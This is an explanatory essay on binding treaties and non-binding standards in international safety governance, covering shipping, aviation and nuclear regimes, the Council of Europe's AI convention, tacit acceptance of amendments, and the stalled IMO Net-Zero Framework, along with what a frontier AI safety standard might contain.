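# Binding Treaties and Non-Binding Standards in the International Governance of AI

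## Who makes and applies international safety rules

Governments agree on international safety rules for technologies whose dangers cross borders, such as merchant ships, airliners and nuclear power stations. Some of these rules are in treaties, which legally bind the states that join them. Others are in detailed advisory codes, which an international body recommends but no state is legally required to follow. Most regimes combine the two and leave part of the application to each government. Governments are now discussing similar rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose misuse or failure could cause severe harm.

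### How a treaty comes to bind a state

No legislature has authority over states, so a country normally becomes bound by an international safety rule by agreeing to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the law on such agreements. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so conventions and protocols count as treaties too. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to excuse a failure. A treaty creates no duties or rights for other states without their consent. However, a treaty rule can come to bind those states if it becomes custom, the unwritten law that grows out of states' general practice. This is unlikely to happen to a technical rule such as a lifeboat specification.

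The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974) is the main treaty on the safety of merchant ships. Governments had written earlier versions in 1914, 1929, 1948 and 1960. Delegates negotiated the 1974 version at what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. They incorporated the amendments made since 1960 and added a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which later technical amendments take effect on a set date unless enough states object.

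The convention was adopted on 1 November 1974. By default, an international conference adopts a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. States could then sign the convention until 1 July 1975. A state can make its signature binding at once, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to the life of the organization's treaties, most multilateral treaties provide for signature subject to ratification. Until a state that signs on those terms makes clear that it will not join, its only duty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

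Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory agrees to be bound by a treaty. The government deposits a document with the treaty's custodian, in this case the head of IMO. Between signing and ratifying, governments can pass the necessary laws and meet the requirements of their own constitutions. A state that missed the signing period can accede instead, which binds it in the same way.

Even a state that has ratified must wait for the treaty to enter into force. The 1974 convention was to take effect twelve months after at least 25 states had joined, provided their merchant fleets together made up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. This prevented either a large group of states with few ships or a handful of shipping powers from bringing it into force alone. It took effect on 25 May 1980, five and a half years after adoption. A state that joins now is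 bound three months after depositing its formal documents. By May 2016 the convention had 162 parties. A party may leave after five years, with at least a year's notice.

The wait can be much longer. Governments adopted a convention on the safe recycling of old ships in May 2009. According to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention*, the treaty needed 15 states and 40 per cent of world tonnage, and the joining states also had to have enough ship-recycling capacity. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) reports that the treaty met these conditions in June 2023, when Bangladesh, one of the largest recycling countries, and Liberia, one of the largest ship registers, both joined. It took effect two years later, in June 2025. Sixteen years is not a typical wait, and two cases are too few to establish one. In general, though, a condition that ensures a treaty covers enough of an industry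 also gives the few countries that host the industry considerable control over when, and whether, the treaty takes effect.

### Three organizations and what they leave to governments

IMO regulates the safety and security of international shipping and the pollution that ships cause, and it looks after more than 50 conventions and agreements. A conference in Geneva adopted its founding convention in March 1948, but the organization came into existence only ten years later. According to IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has 176 member states and a staff of around 300 in London. All members sit in its Assembly, which elects a Council of 40. InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026) explains that half of the Council's seats go to the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services or in seaborne trade, and the other half to states that have a special interest in shipping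 and make the Council geographically representative.

The 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, known as the Chicago Convention (United Nations, 1948), created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states. ICAO's Council, now 36 states, adopts technical rules for international flight called Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs), which form annexes to the convention. They cover airworthiness, pilot licensing, air traffic control, airports and accident investigation, among other things. Member states undertake to work together for "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their regulations, and a state whose rules differ from an international standard must notify ICAO of the difference.

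The third body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a similar agency in 1953. World Nuclear News' *IAEA counts 150 members* (2009) reports that the United Nations approved the IAEA's Statute in October 1956 and that it came into force in July 1957. The IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024) reports that the Statute needed 18 ratifications to come into force, and counts 180 members as of November 2024. The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and publishes standards for nuclear safety. It also runs safeguards, the measures, including inspections, by which it verifies that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Safeguards are the closest any of the three organizations comes to checking facilities with its own staff, but the inspectors check where the material is, not whether the reactor is safe.

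National authorities, rather than any of the three organizations, certify ships, aircraft and reactors. Under the Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft is registered issues its certificate of airworthiness or validates one issued by another state. ICAO describes the interpretation and implementation of its standards as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and other countries with nuclear power have their own regulators. IMO has no power to enforce its conventions, but its members have given it one unusual authority, which concerns seafarers' training. Since 1997, an IMO committee has judged whether each country's training and examination system meets the treaty, though the country still certifies the seafarers.

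The international bodies examine governments. ICAO's audits look at the laws, staff and other capacities of states and do not cover airlines or airports, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. IMO has a similar scheme, compulsory since 2016, and has audited 168 of its members.

Parties to the Chicago Convention must recognize each other's airworthiness certificates, provided that the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. Without this rule, an airliner might need a new approval at every destination. Mutual recognition also makes passengers everywhere depend on how carefully foreign authorities certify aircraft.

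### One cargo ship

Suppose a Greek company owns a bulk carrier, registers it in Liberia and sends it to Rotterdam with a cargo of ore. Its lifeboats must be fit for use, and four groups of people help ensure that they are.

Safety rules for ships begin with the delegates who wrote the treaty. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, a summary of the convention by chapter, lists a chapter on life-saving equipment that makes a separate, more technical code compulsory. On paper every party has the same rule, but requirements still vary. States outside the treaty have no duty to apply it, and national law governs whatever the treaty does not expressly cover. Amendments concerning a ship's structure normally apply only to ships whose construction begins after the amendment takes effect, so two carriers may lawfully meet different requirements because one is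 older.

Next, Liberia has to turn the treaty into Liberian law. The treaty applies to ships through their flag state, the country where they are registered, and each party promises to pass all the laws and regulations needed to give the treaty full effect. The wording can change at this stage because national drafters must meet the treaty's requirements and also fit the result into existing law. This takes several rounds of drafting, and one country may finish years before another.

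A surveyor must then inspect the ship, including its lifeboats, and sign the certificate that serves as its proof of compliance. Liberia may send its own surveyors or authorize a private body to act for it. Good rules help little if the survey is careless. According to IMO's *Implementation, Control and Coordination*, casualty rates and detentions of ships in port differ greatly between states with an established administration and experienced surveyors and states that cannot do the job properly. It attributes the difference to a lack of expertise and resources, which needs a different remedy from unwillingness. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, grades registers on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that ten large registers, including Liberia's, had at most one bad mark each. Together they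 account for about 70 per cent of the world's commercial fleet, so by that measure the weakest administrations supervise a minority of the fleet.

The ship finally reaches Rotterdam, where Dutch officers may inspect it under port state control, the power of a country to check foreign ships in its ports. They usually accept the Liberian certificate. If they have "clear grounds" to believe that the ship does not substantially match it, they can detain the ship until it can sail without danger to those on board. Inspectors may disagree in good faith about what counts as clear grounds, and one port may detain a ship that another would let leave on time. Liberia again decides the penalty for an offence on the high seas.

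International safety rules can fail to be uniform in three ways. States may not all adopt the same rule, the only one of these failures that ratification counts measure. States that adopt it may write it differently into their national laws. Even where those laws match, surveyors and inspectors may apply them differently.

### What a frontier AI safety standard would contain

A common standard for frontier AI would begin with tests of a model's capabilities before release. Testers would try to find out whether the model can, for instance, break into well-defended computer networks or guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The results are of little use without risk thresholds, the levels at which a developer must add safeguards, hold the model back or stop developing it.

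The standard would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that the model runs on. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines and strip out its safeguards, and no later rule about release can undo that. Developers would have to report incidents to an authority, such as a theft of weights or an attack carried out with a model's help, so that others can take precautions. Independent auditors would check that the developer ran the tests, respected the thresholds and kept the weights secure.

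Developers would do much of the daily work, as shipowners do. But a government would have to turn the standard into law, find staff able to judge a developer's tests, and decide what to do about a model that fails. Other governments would have to decide whether to trust that judgement or repeat the work. The bulk carrier's problems could all recur. Two countries with identical treaty obligations could also end up with very different safety rules. Both might adopt the sentence "developers shall test for dangerous biological capabilities before release", but one regulator might accept an afternoon of multiple-choice questions while the other requires months of trials with volunteers.

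It is undecided who would write such a standard. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorts them into seven models, from scientific panels to enforcers of restrictions. It also considers other routes, such as adapting existing organizations like IMO and ICAO, or relying on national laws that have effects abroad. The review warns that proposals based on organizations set up decades ago may underestimate how far conditions have changed. States now often prefer to extend existing rules and bodies, and US policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements, so even a sound proposal may fail to win support.

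Governments can also decide separately, for each part of a standard, whether to put it in a binding treaty or an advisory code and how much to leave to each state. They could bind themselves to report incidents and admit auditors, leave the test methods in a code that experts revise as models change, and let each state set its own thresholds. Or they could fix the thresholds by treaty and leave reporting voluntary.

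## What makes an international rule binding

An international rule binds a state if the state would breach international law by disobeying it. A treaty rule binds a state only if the treaty is in force, the state has joined it, and the governments that wrote the text meant it to create legal duties.

Governments usually make plain whether they intend an agreement to be binding. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) lists the usual signs that they do: the language of duty, provision for signature and ratification, and registration with the United Nations. If the signs are unclear, lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding, so governments that want to avoid legal duties have to say so. The states that adopted the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 East–West declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it was not eligible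 for registration with the UN. In 1992 governments titled a text on forests a "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles".

A state that breaks a binding rule becomes legally responsible even if no official intended the breach. The injured state can demand that the offender restore the situation that existed before the breach or, if that is not possible, pay compensation. It may also retaliate within limits, for instance by withdrawing an equivalent trade concession. If the text is non-binding, a state can only protest and apply political pressure. Usually only an injured state may bring a legal claim, which makes safety rules harder to enforce because a state can regulate laxly for years without injuring anyone.

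### Precision, strictness, enforcement and compliance

Whether a rule is legally binding does not depend on how detailed, demanding, well policed or widely obeyed it is, though people often say "binding" when they mean one of these qualities.

A rule's level of detail does not determine whether it is binding. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons obliges its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, though it is hard to say when a state has failed to do so. Agenda 21, the action plan that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, is not binding, though it contains elaborate norms on many subjects.

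Precision is also different from strictness, which is how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten less than usual. They will slow to 40, but a speed limit of 55, though far more precise, would not slow them at all. Legal form does not make a rule strict either. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) notes that when the United States and Russia signed a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in 2002, the White House described it as codifying cuts that the two presidents had already announced. A non-binding declaration could have contained the same cuts.

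Enforcement is a poor test of law, because almost no international institution can force a state to obey. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, yet it gives outside bodies almost no authority. Raustiala points out that courts are unlikely ever to enforce many rules of domestic constitutional law, and that nobody calls those rules soft law.

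Compliance means only that conduct matches the rule. A country whose ships already meet the lifeboat rules in SOLAS complies with them on the day it joins the treaty, without changing anything. Raustiala, quoted in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), therefore separates compliance from effectiveness, which requires that the rule caused the conduct. Whether binding rules are more effective than advisory ones is an empirical question.

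### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues grade how legalized international rules are on three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the authority states have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules. They deliberately leave out how strict a rule is and whether states comply with it. If compliance were part of the definition of legalization, nobody could test whether legalization makes states comply.

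Each dimension has degrees. The strongest obligations are unconditional, such as the rule that an embassy's archives are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". Duties that a party can exit are weaker. Most arms control agreements, for example, let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Duties to try are weaker still, such as the duty of International Monetary Fund members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Recommendations and texts that expressly disclaim legal force are the weakest. Delegation ranges from ordinary political bargaining, through mediation and arbitration, to courts that issue binding judgments and hear cases from private individuals.

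For quick comparison, the paper reduces each dimension to high or low. Four of its examples show how freely the dimensions combine.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
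| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Low | High | Low |

The trade agreement scores high on delegation because the organization's tribunals could rule on disputes about it. The ozone convention was a binding treaty but consisted mostly of general promises. The protocol that followed two years later added precise rules but gave little authority to third parties. A scale with only two grades is crude, since the paper itself calls the Helsinki Final Act only moderately precise.

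On this scale, the lifeboat rules would be close to the Montreal Protocol. They bind the parties and rest on a detailed technical code, but the IMO cannot enforce them. A technical standard that an agency only recommends would be in the same row as the Helsinki Final Act, where Abbott and colleagues put technical standards. States often have reason to follow such standards anyway if they expect others to do the same.

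The paper gives most weight to obligation, then to delegation, and least to precision, because a body with authority to interpret a vague rule can make it precise over time. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community prohibited agreements between firms that distort competition, and European courts and institutions gradually developed that phrase into detailed law. Where no one has that authority, states interpret for themselves the vague rules that are supposed to restrain them. A treaty that said only that developers must test for dangerous biological capabilities before release would have this problem. A stronger obligation would not solve it, but governments could write the test methods into the treaty or appoint someone to define them.

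### Whether law comes in degrees

Under this scheme, hard law means binding rules that are precise, or that a court or regulator can make precise, and that give third parties authority to interpret and implement them. Rules that fall short on any of the three dimensions are soft law. The ozone convention is therefore soft law, although it is a treaty that binds every party.

Raustiala objects to this usage. He accepts that agreements differ by degree in how much they demand and how closely anyone monitors them, but he holds that an agreement is either legally binding or not. He cites the lawyer Jan Klabbers, who borrows the philosopher David Hume's remark that half rights and half obligations seem natural in everyday life but are "perfect absurdities" in law.

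A treaty is still binding when it is weakly worded and requires a state only to try. In a dispute over charges at Heathrow airport, arbitrators had to decide what "best efforts" required in an air services agreement between the United States and Britain. The phrase demanded little, but it was a legal commitment that one side could take to arbitration. The status of some other texts is uncertain. The International Court of Justice held that notes which Qatar and Bahrain had each exchanged with Saudi Arabia amounted to a treaty between Qatar and Bahrain. Raustiala regards such cases as highly unusual. Even in these cases a text is either binding or not, though it can be hard to tell which.

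Shaffer and Pollack think each camp is right from its own standpoint. A judge deciding a case needs to know whether the rule is binding. Negotiators drafting an agreement can make it more or less constraining in many ways, and Shaffer and Pollack prefer the sliding scale because they study negotiators' choices. Guzman and Meyer (2010) report in *International Soft Law* that scholars still disagree, even about whether soft law is a coherent category.

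In the narrower sense, soft law covers only instruments that do not bind: advisory codes, declarations, guidelines and voluntary commitments. Raustiala's usage is safer for designing safety rules because vague rules and non-binding rules need different remedies. A government that finds a treaty too vague needs a protocol or an interpreting body, while one that finds a detailed advisory code too easy to ignore needs other states to accept it as law.

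### Why states choose hard or soft law

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two members of the group behind the scheme, explained the choice in a companion article. As Shaffer and Pollack summarize their argument, states fear that others will take the benefits of a deal without keeping their side of it. Binding agreements discourage this because a state that breaks one is exposed to legal claims and greater damage to its reputation. A treaty may also require new domestic legislation, which people at home can use to hold their government to its promise. A court or committee can fill the gaps that negotiators failed to foresee. Hard law therefore suits problems in which cooperation brings large gains and cheating is both tempting and harmful.

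Governments bargain longer and harder over binding commitments, and they resist binding rules in areas they consider their own business. Treaties can also be hard to adapt when circumstances change. Abbott and Snidal expect states to turn to softer forms of law when there are many parties, when the facts are uncertain, when ratification at home will be difficult, or when the subject is politically charged or the gains fall unevenly. Soft law can even be more ambitious, because a government may accept a demanding target if missing it does not break the law. Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law sometimes prepares the way for a treaty, but argue that it is often preferable on its own terms.

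Frontier AI has features from both lists. A country that let its developers skip safety tests might gain an advantage over its rivals, which is a reason to bind every country. But the facts are uncertain and testing methods keep changing, so there is also reason not to write those methods into a treaty.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that states use binding and non-binding rules to cooperate, but also use one kind to undermine the other. They cite the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. A government that dislikes a binding rule but lacks the support to replace it may promote a new advisory text to weaken it. A growing number of AI declarations is therefore not in itself evidence that governments are moving towards a treaty.

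### The Council of Europe's AI convention

An AI treaty already exists, and it is a hard case for any definition of a binding rule. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the detail to later protocols or decisions. The Council of Europe describes this one as the first legally binding international treaty in its field. Its member states drafted it with the EU, observers such as the United States and Japan, and other non-members, including Israel and Uruguay.

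The treaty requires its parties to ensure that activities throughout the life of an AI system follow principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and reliability. People affected by an AI-based decision must have enough information to challenge it and a way to complain. Governments must ensure repeated assessment of the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they may ban or suspend certain uses. The treaty is deliberately neutral about technology and sets no test or threshold for frontier models.

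The treaty has wide exemptions. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research and development exemption matters for frontier AI because developers test a model for dangerous capabilities, and have to start protecting its weights, while it is still in development.

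Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, explains that a treaty on AI could reach companies by obliging states to pass domestic laws, and that direct duties on corporations are less common in international law. The convention covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take other appropriate measures that fit the convention's purpose. Norway chose to apply the principles and obligations when it signed, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act, a detailed regulation it had already passed.

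Critics see this as a large gap. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had asked for a binding instrument addressed to all stakeholders, though it warmly welcomed the final draft. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the treaty to be less effective because it exempts most private-sector activity. "Exempts" is a little strong, since every party must address the risks from private companies in some way, but two parties could satisfy the same article with very different domestic rules. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors partly to its origin as a Council of Europe treaty.

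A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, is to review how the parties carry out the convention and make recommendations. It is not a court and cannot impose penalties. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the convention would therefore score like the 1985 ozone convention, with high obligation but low precision and delegation.

However, the convention does not currently bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 21 parties had signed by October 2026 and only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four remaining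 ratifications must come from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. No EU country has signed in its own name.

So far, the other signatories have only the usual duty of a signatory under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If two states sign a treaty to hand over a dam, the one that holds it may not destroy it while its parliament debates ratification. But signing does not oblige Japan or Canada to pass an AI law, assess any risks or set up a complaints procedure. The treaty's duties are so general that it is hard to think of an act that would defeat them in advance, since a government that repealed an AI law could always pass another. Article 18 also applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, and the EU's position is similar.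 EU companies have to obey the AI Act because it is EU law, whether or not the treaty is in force.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to a September 2026 article on his work in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. It is hard in form because it is a treaty, not a recommendation or an ethical code, but for now it serves mainly to signal support, since its institutions have not started work. Signatories gain a reputation for backing AI rules based on human rights without having to change their own laws immediately. Portfolio gives two possible reasons for the delay. Approval at home takes time, and governments may be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually build shared expectations that narrow their freedom to regulate while competitors accept no similar duties.

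The convention's two years without entering into force are weak evidence for the second reason, because SOLAS took five and a half years to enter into force and the ship-recycling convention took sixteen. The fact that only the EU has ratified fits Jimoh's reading better. The EU already had a detailed AI law through which it could carry out the convention, so ratifying probably demanded less of it than of most other signatories.

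## Updating binding technical rules without new ratification

Ships and equipment change, so governments need a way to update the technical rules in a treaty. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but IMO reports that none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Delegates had to write them into the new convention of 1974, which took effect in 1980, 14 years after governments agreed the first amendments.

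Amendment became harder as more states joined. The 1974 convention needed 25 states to enter into force, but by May 2016 it had 162 parties, so acceptance by two thirds would have taken 108. A government that supported an amendment but had not completed the paperwork delayed it as much as one that opposed it.

### How tacit acceptance works

Under tacit acceptance, a government that does not object to an amendment is treated as having accepted it. Article VIII of the 1974 convention, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out the procedure. For example, a government that wants lifeboat engines to start at lower temperatures sends its proposal to the head of IMO, who circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. Every party to the convention, including states outside IMO, may take part in the committee's decision.

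To adopt the amendment, at least a third of the parties must be present and two thirds of those voting must be in favour. With 162 parties, at least 54 must be present, so 36 votes could be enough, or fewer if some delegations abstained.

IMO then sends the adopted text to all parties, and a waiting period begins. It lasts two years unless the committee, again by two thirds, sets a different period of at least one year. Unless enough governments object in that time, the amendment counts as accepted, and six months later it enters into force for every party that has not objected. According to IMO, amendments usually enter into force 18 to 24 months after adoption. The default would be about 30 months, so the committee evidently shortens the waiting period routinely. One set of amendments adopted on 20 May 2004 took effect on 1 July 2006, a little over 25 months later.

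An amendment fails for everyone if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise, an objection exempts only the state that made it, and other parties no longer have to accept that state's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. If Liberia objected to the new engine rule, Dutch inspectors in Rotterdam could disregard the part of a Liberian certificate that deals with lifeboat engines.

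A government that only needs more time can instead give notice that it will not apply the amendment for up to a year after it takes effect, or longer if the committee has allowed it. Other parties must keep honouring its certificates during that time.

Tacit acceptance does not apply to changes to the convention's articles or to the annex's first chapter, which contains the general rules on surveys and certificates. These changes still need express acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. Article VIII, which contains the right to object, is itself one of the articles, so no government can lose that right by staying silent.

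### Who could block an amendment

SOLAS had 162 parties in 2016, so 55 objections would have stopped an amendment. Even if all 176 IMO members had joined since then, 59 would be enough.

Under the old procedure, the same 55 states could have blocked the amendment by doing nothing, because 107 acceptances would have been one too few. Blocking it under tacit acceptance also takes 55 governments, but each must decide to object and write to IMO before the deadline.

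The tonnage threshold requires far fewer states. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, gives the size of the largest registers in deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity. Lloyd's List's *Top 10 flag states 2025* uses gross tonnage, as the convention does, but omits the world total needed to calculate shares.

| Register | Deadweight tons, January 2026 (millions) | Running share of world deadweight | Gross tons, November 2025 (millions) |
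|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 18% | almost 300 |
| Panama | 350 | 32% | about 255 |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 45% | almost 200 |

The three largest registers hold a little less than half of total deadweight tonnage, and Singapore and Hong Kong, the next two, bring the share to 58 per cent. Adding the larger of those two to the first three would take the total just past half, so four governments could probably block an amendment that more than 150 others supported. The number of governments needed might differ by one if the shares were measured in gross tonnage. Hong Kong is not a state, so China would have to object on behalf of Hong Kong's ships.

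The threshold gives power to the countries where ships are registered, which are often not the countries where their owners are based. Greek companies own more carrying capacity than those of any other country, but the Greek flag ranks tenth by gross tonnage. A Greek shipowner who opposes an amendment may therefore gain more by lobbying Liberia, which registers more tonnage, than by lobbying Greece.

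Governments take the tonnage threshold into account. IMO members have approved, but not yet adopted, a SOLAS amendment that would give coastal states free tracking data on ships within 1,000 nautical miles. According to the Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO*, enough states have expressed reservations that the amendment could fail because of the tonnage threshold. A similar threshold in an AI treaty, weighted for instance by computing capacity, might let one or two governments block any amendment.

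### The aviation version

Aviation's procedure is harder to block. Under Article 90 of the Chicago Convention, the ICAO Council adopts annexes and amendments to them by a two-thirds vote, or 24 of its 36 members. The Council then sends the text to all member states, and it takes effect after three months, or a longer period that the Council sets, unless a majority of states (97 of 193) registers disapproval. The procedure has no second threshold based on the size of a country's airlines or aircraft fleet, so the large aviation powers cannot block a standard by themselves after the Council has adopted it.

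Most governments have no vote on adopting aviation standards either, whereas any party to SOLAS can vote in the Maritime Safety Committee. This is tolerable because a state that does not want to follow an aviation standard can notify ICAO of a difference, even after the standard has taken effect. As in shipping, the quick procedure covers only the annexes. Amending the Chicago Convention itself requires ratification by at least two thirds of the member states.

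### Whether silence is consent

Silence is weak evidence that a government agrees with an amendment, because its maritime administration may have too few staff to have read the text. This worry is realistic, since IMO itself attributes the poor record of some flag states to a lack of expertise and resources. National parliaments also lose a say. A parliament may have debated SOLAS before the country joined, but an amendment can bind the country decades later without a vote there.

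Defenders of tacit acceptance can answer that every party consented when it joined a convention that already contained Article VIII, since agreeing to a procedure for making rules is a normal way of agreeing to the resulting rules. Governments limited the procedure to the technical chapters and kept the right to object, and a party that dislikes the rules can leave the convention. Express acceptance has a consent problem too, since 55 governments that have not responded can block an amendment that 107 have accepted.

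The answer seems legally right, but it is politically weaker when an amendment goes beyond anything governments had in mind when they joined. They could foresee that a committee would revise the rules for lifeboat engines, but if it used the same procedure to impose a new kind of obligation, some of them would deny having consented to it. The right to object also protects a country with a large shipping register less than it appears to, because port inspectors abroad could stop accepting part of its ships' certificates.

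### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2025 IMO's members came close to using tacit acceptance for a rule of that kind, the Net-Zero Framework. It is a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 per cent of shipping's emissions. As IMO describes it, each ship would have to keep its fuel's emissions per unit of energy below a limit that tightens every year. A ship that exceeded the limit would have to obtain credits from cleaner ships or pay into an international fund. The fund would help developing countries with the transition and reward ships that use the cleanest fuels.

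Supporters of the IMO's Net-Zero Framework drafted it as an amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. MARPOL amendments, like those to SOLAS, take effect by tacit acceptance, but faster, because governments can have as little as ten months to object and the amendment enters into force six months after that. An amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if parties with half of world tonnage do. A third of the Annex VI parties is 36 by the IMO's count of 108, or 37 by the count of 111 in Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework*.

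In April 2025 IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO’s climate deal sets course*. Adoption, due that October, needed two thirds of the Annex VI parties that voted yes or no. If all the states voting in April were parties, the same votes would have easily met that threshold, at 80 per cent. But that percentage overstates the support. BIMCO, the shipowners' association, points out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that many states with strong views had abstained and that the United States had not attended. The Trump administration then campaigned against the framework all summer and threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it, as National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* reports.

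The committee met again on 14 October 2025. On the second day the United States asked it to drop tacit acceptance for the framework and require express acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia argued that a slower procedure suited a proposal that divided members so deeply and might raise the cost of trade. The American delegation called tacit acceptance a tactic to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal".

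Denmark, Canada, Kenya and the EU states led a majority that wanted to keep the usual procedure. They replied that IMO had used it for more than 50 years, that nobody had questioned it for this framework until that day, and that changing it could hamper later rules. Brazil's delegate said that express acceptance "sometimes simply does not work". The World Shipping Council, a trade association, expected delays of years or even decades. China had voted for the framework the day before but now appeared to favour express acceptance.

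The change would have caused problems beyond delay. BIMCO explains that the draft contained fixed dates that began just after the 16 months that tacit acceptance would take. If acceptances had arrived over several years, some of those dates would have passed before the framework took effect, and BIMCO could not rule out that duties would have applied retroactively.

Several governments also questioned MARPOL's scope, doubting that a treaty on pollution could create a fund that collects money from ships. IMO's legal staff advised that it could if the parties decided it should. In November 2026, however, some delegations were still arguing that compulsory payments fell outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

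The committee never voted on the acceptance procedure. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting, and a majority agreed to stop for a year.

Keeping tacit acceptance might not have saved the framework. At the committee's next session, which ended on 1 May 2026, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *UCL Sees Pendulum Swinging Back to NZF Favour*. That is 54 per cent in favour, well short of the two thirds needed for adoption. Fifty-one is also more than the 36 or 37 parties needed to block the amendment after adoption, though some of the 51 may not be parties to Annex VI, and wanting changes is a smaller step than formally objecting. Schuler's (2026) *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* reports that the opponents included Liberia and Panama. Those two registers hold about a third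 of the world's carrying capacity, so the opponents could have reached the tonnage threshold if a few more large registers had joined them.

The October 2025 adjournment also delayed the package's three other amendments, including one to limit air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic. The committee adopted this uncontroversial measure separately, through the usual process, at its spring 2026 session. According to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026), it enters into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after adoption, and its limits apply to ships a year later.

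The committee's latest session ended on 4 December 2026 without members reopening the adjourned meeting at which they could have adopted the framework. Arsenio Dominguez, the head of IMO, said that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification arrangements that would have to follow (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members instead agreed on an outline for a new legal text. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

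Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the framework. The outline starts with one emissions limit rather than the framework's two, does not specify how strict that limit will be, and would let companies invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Talks will continue in April and October 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*.

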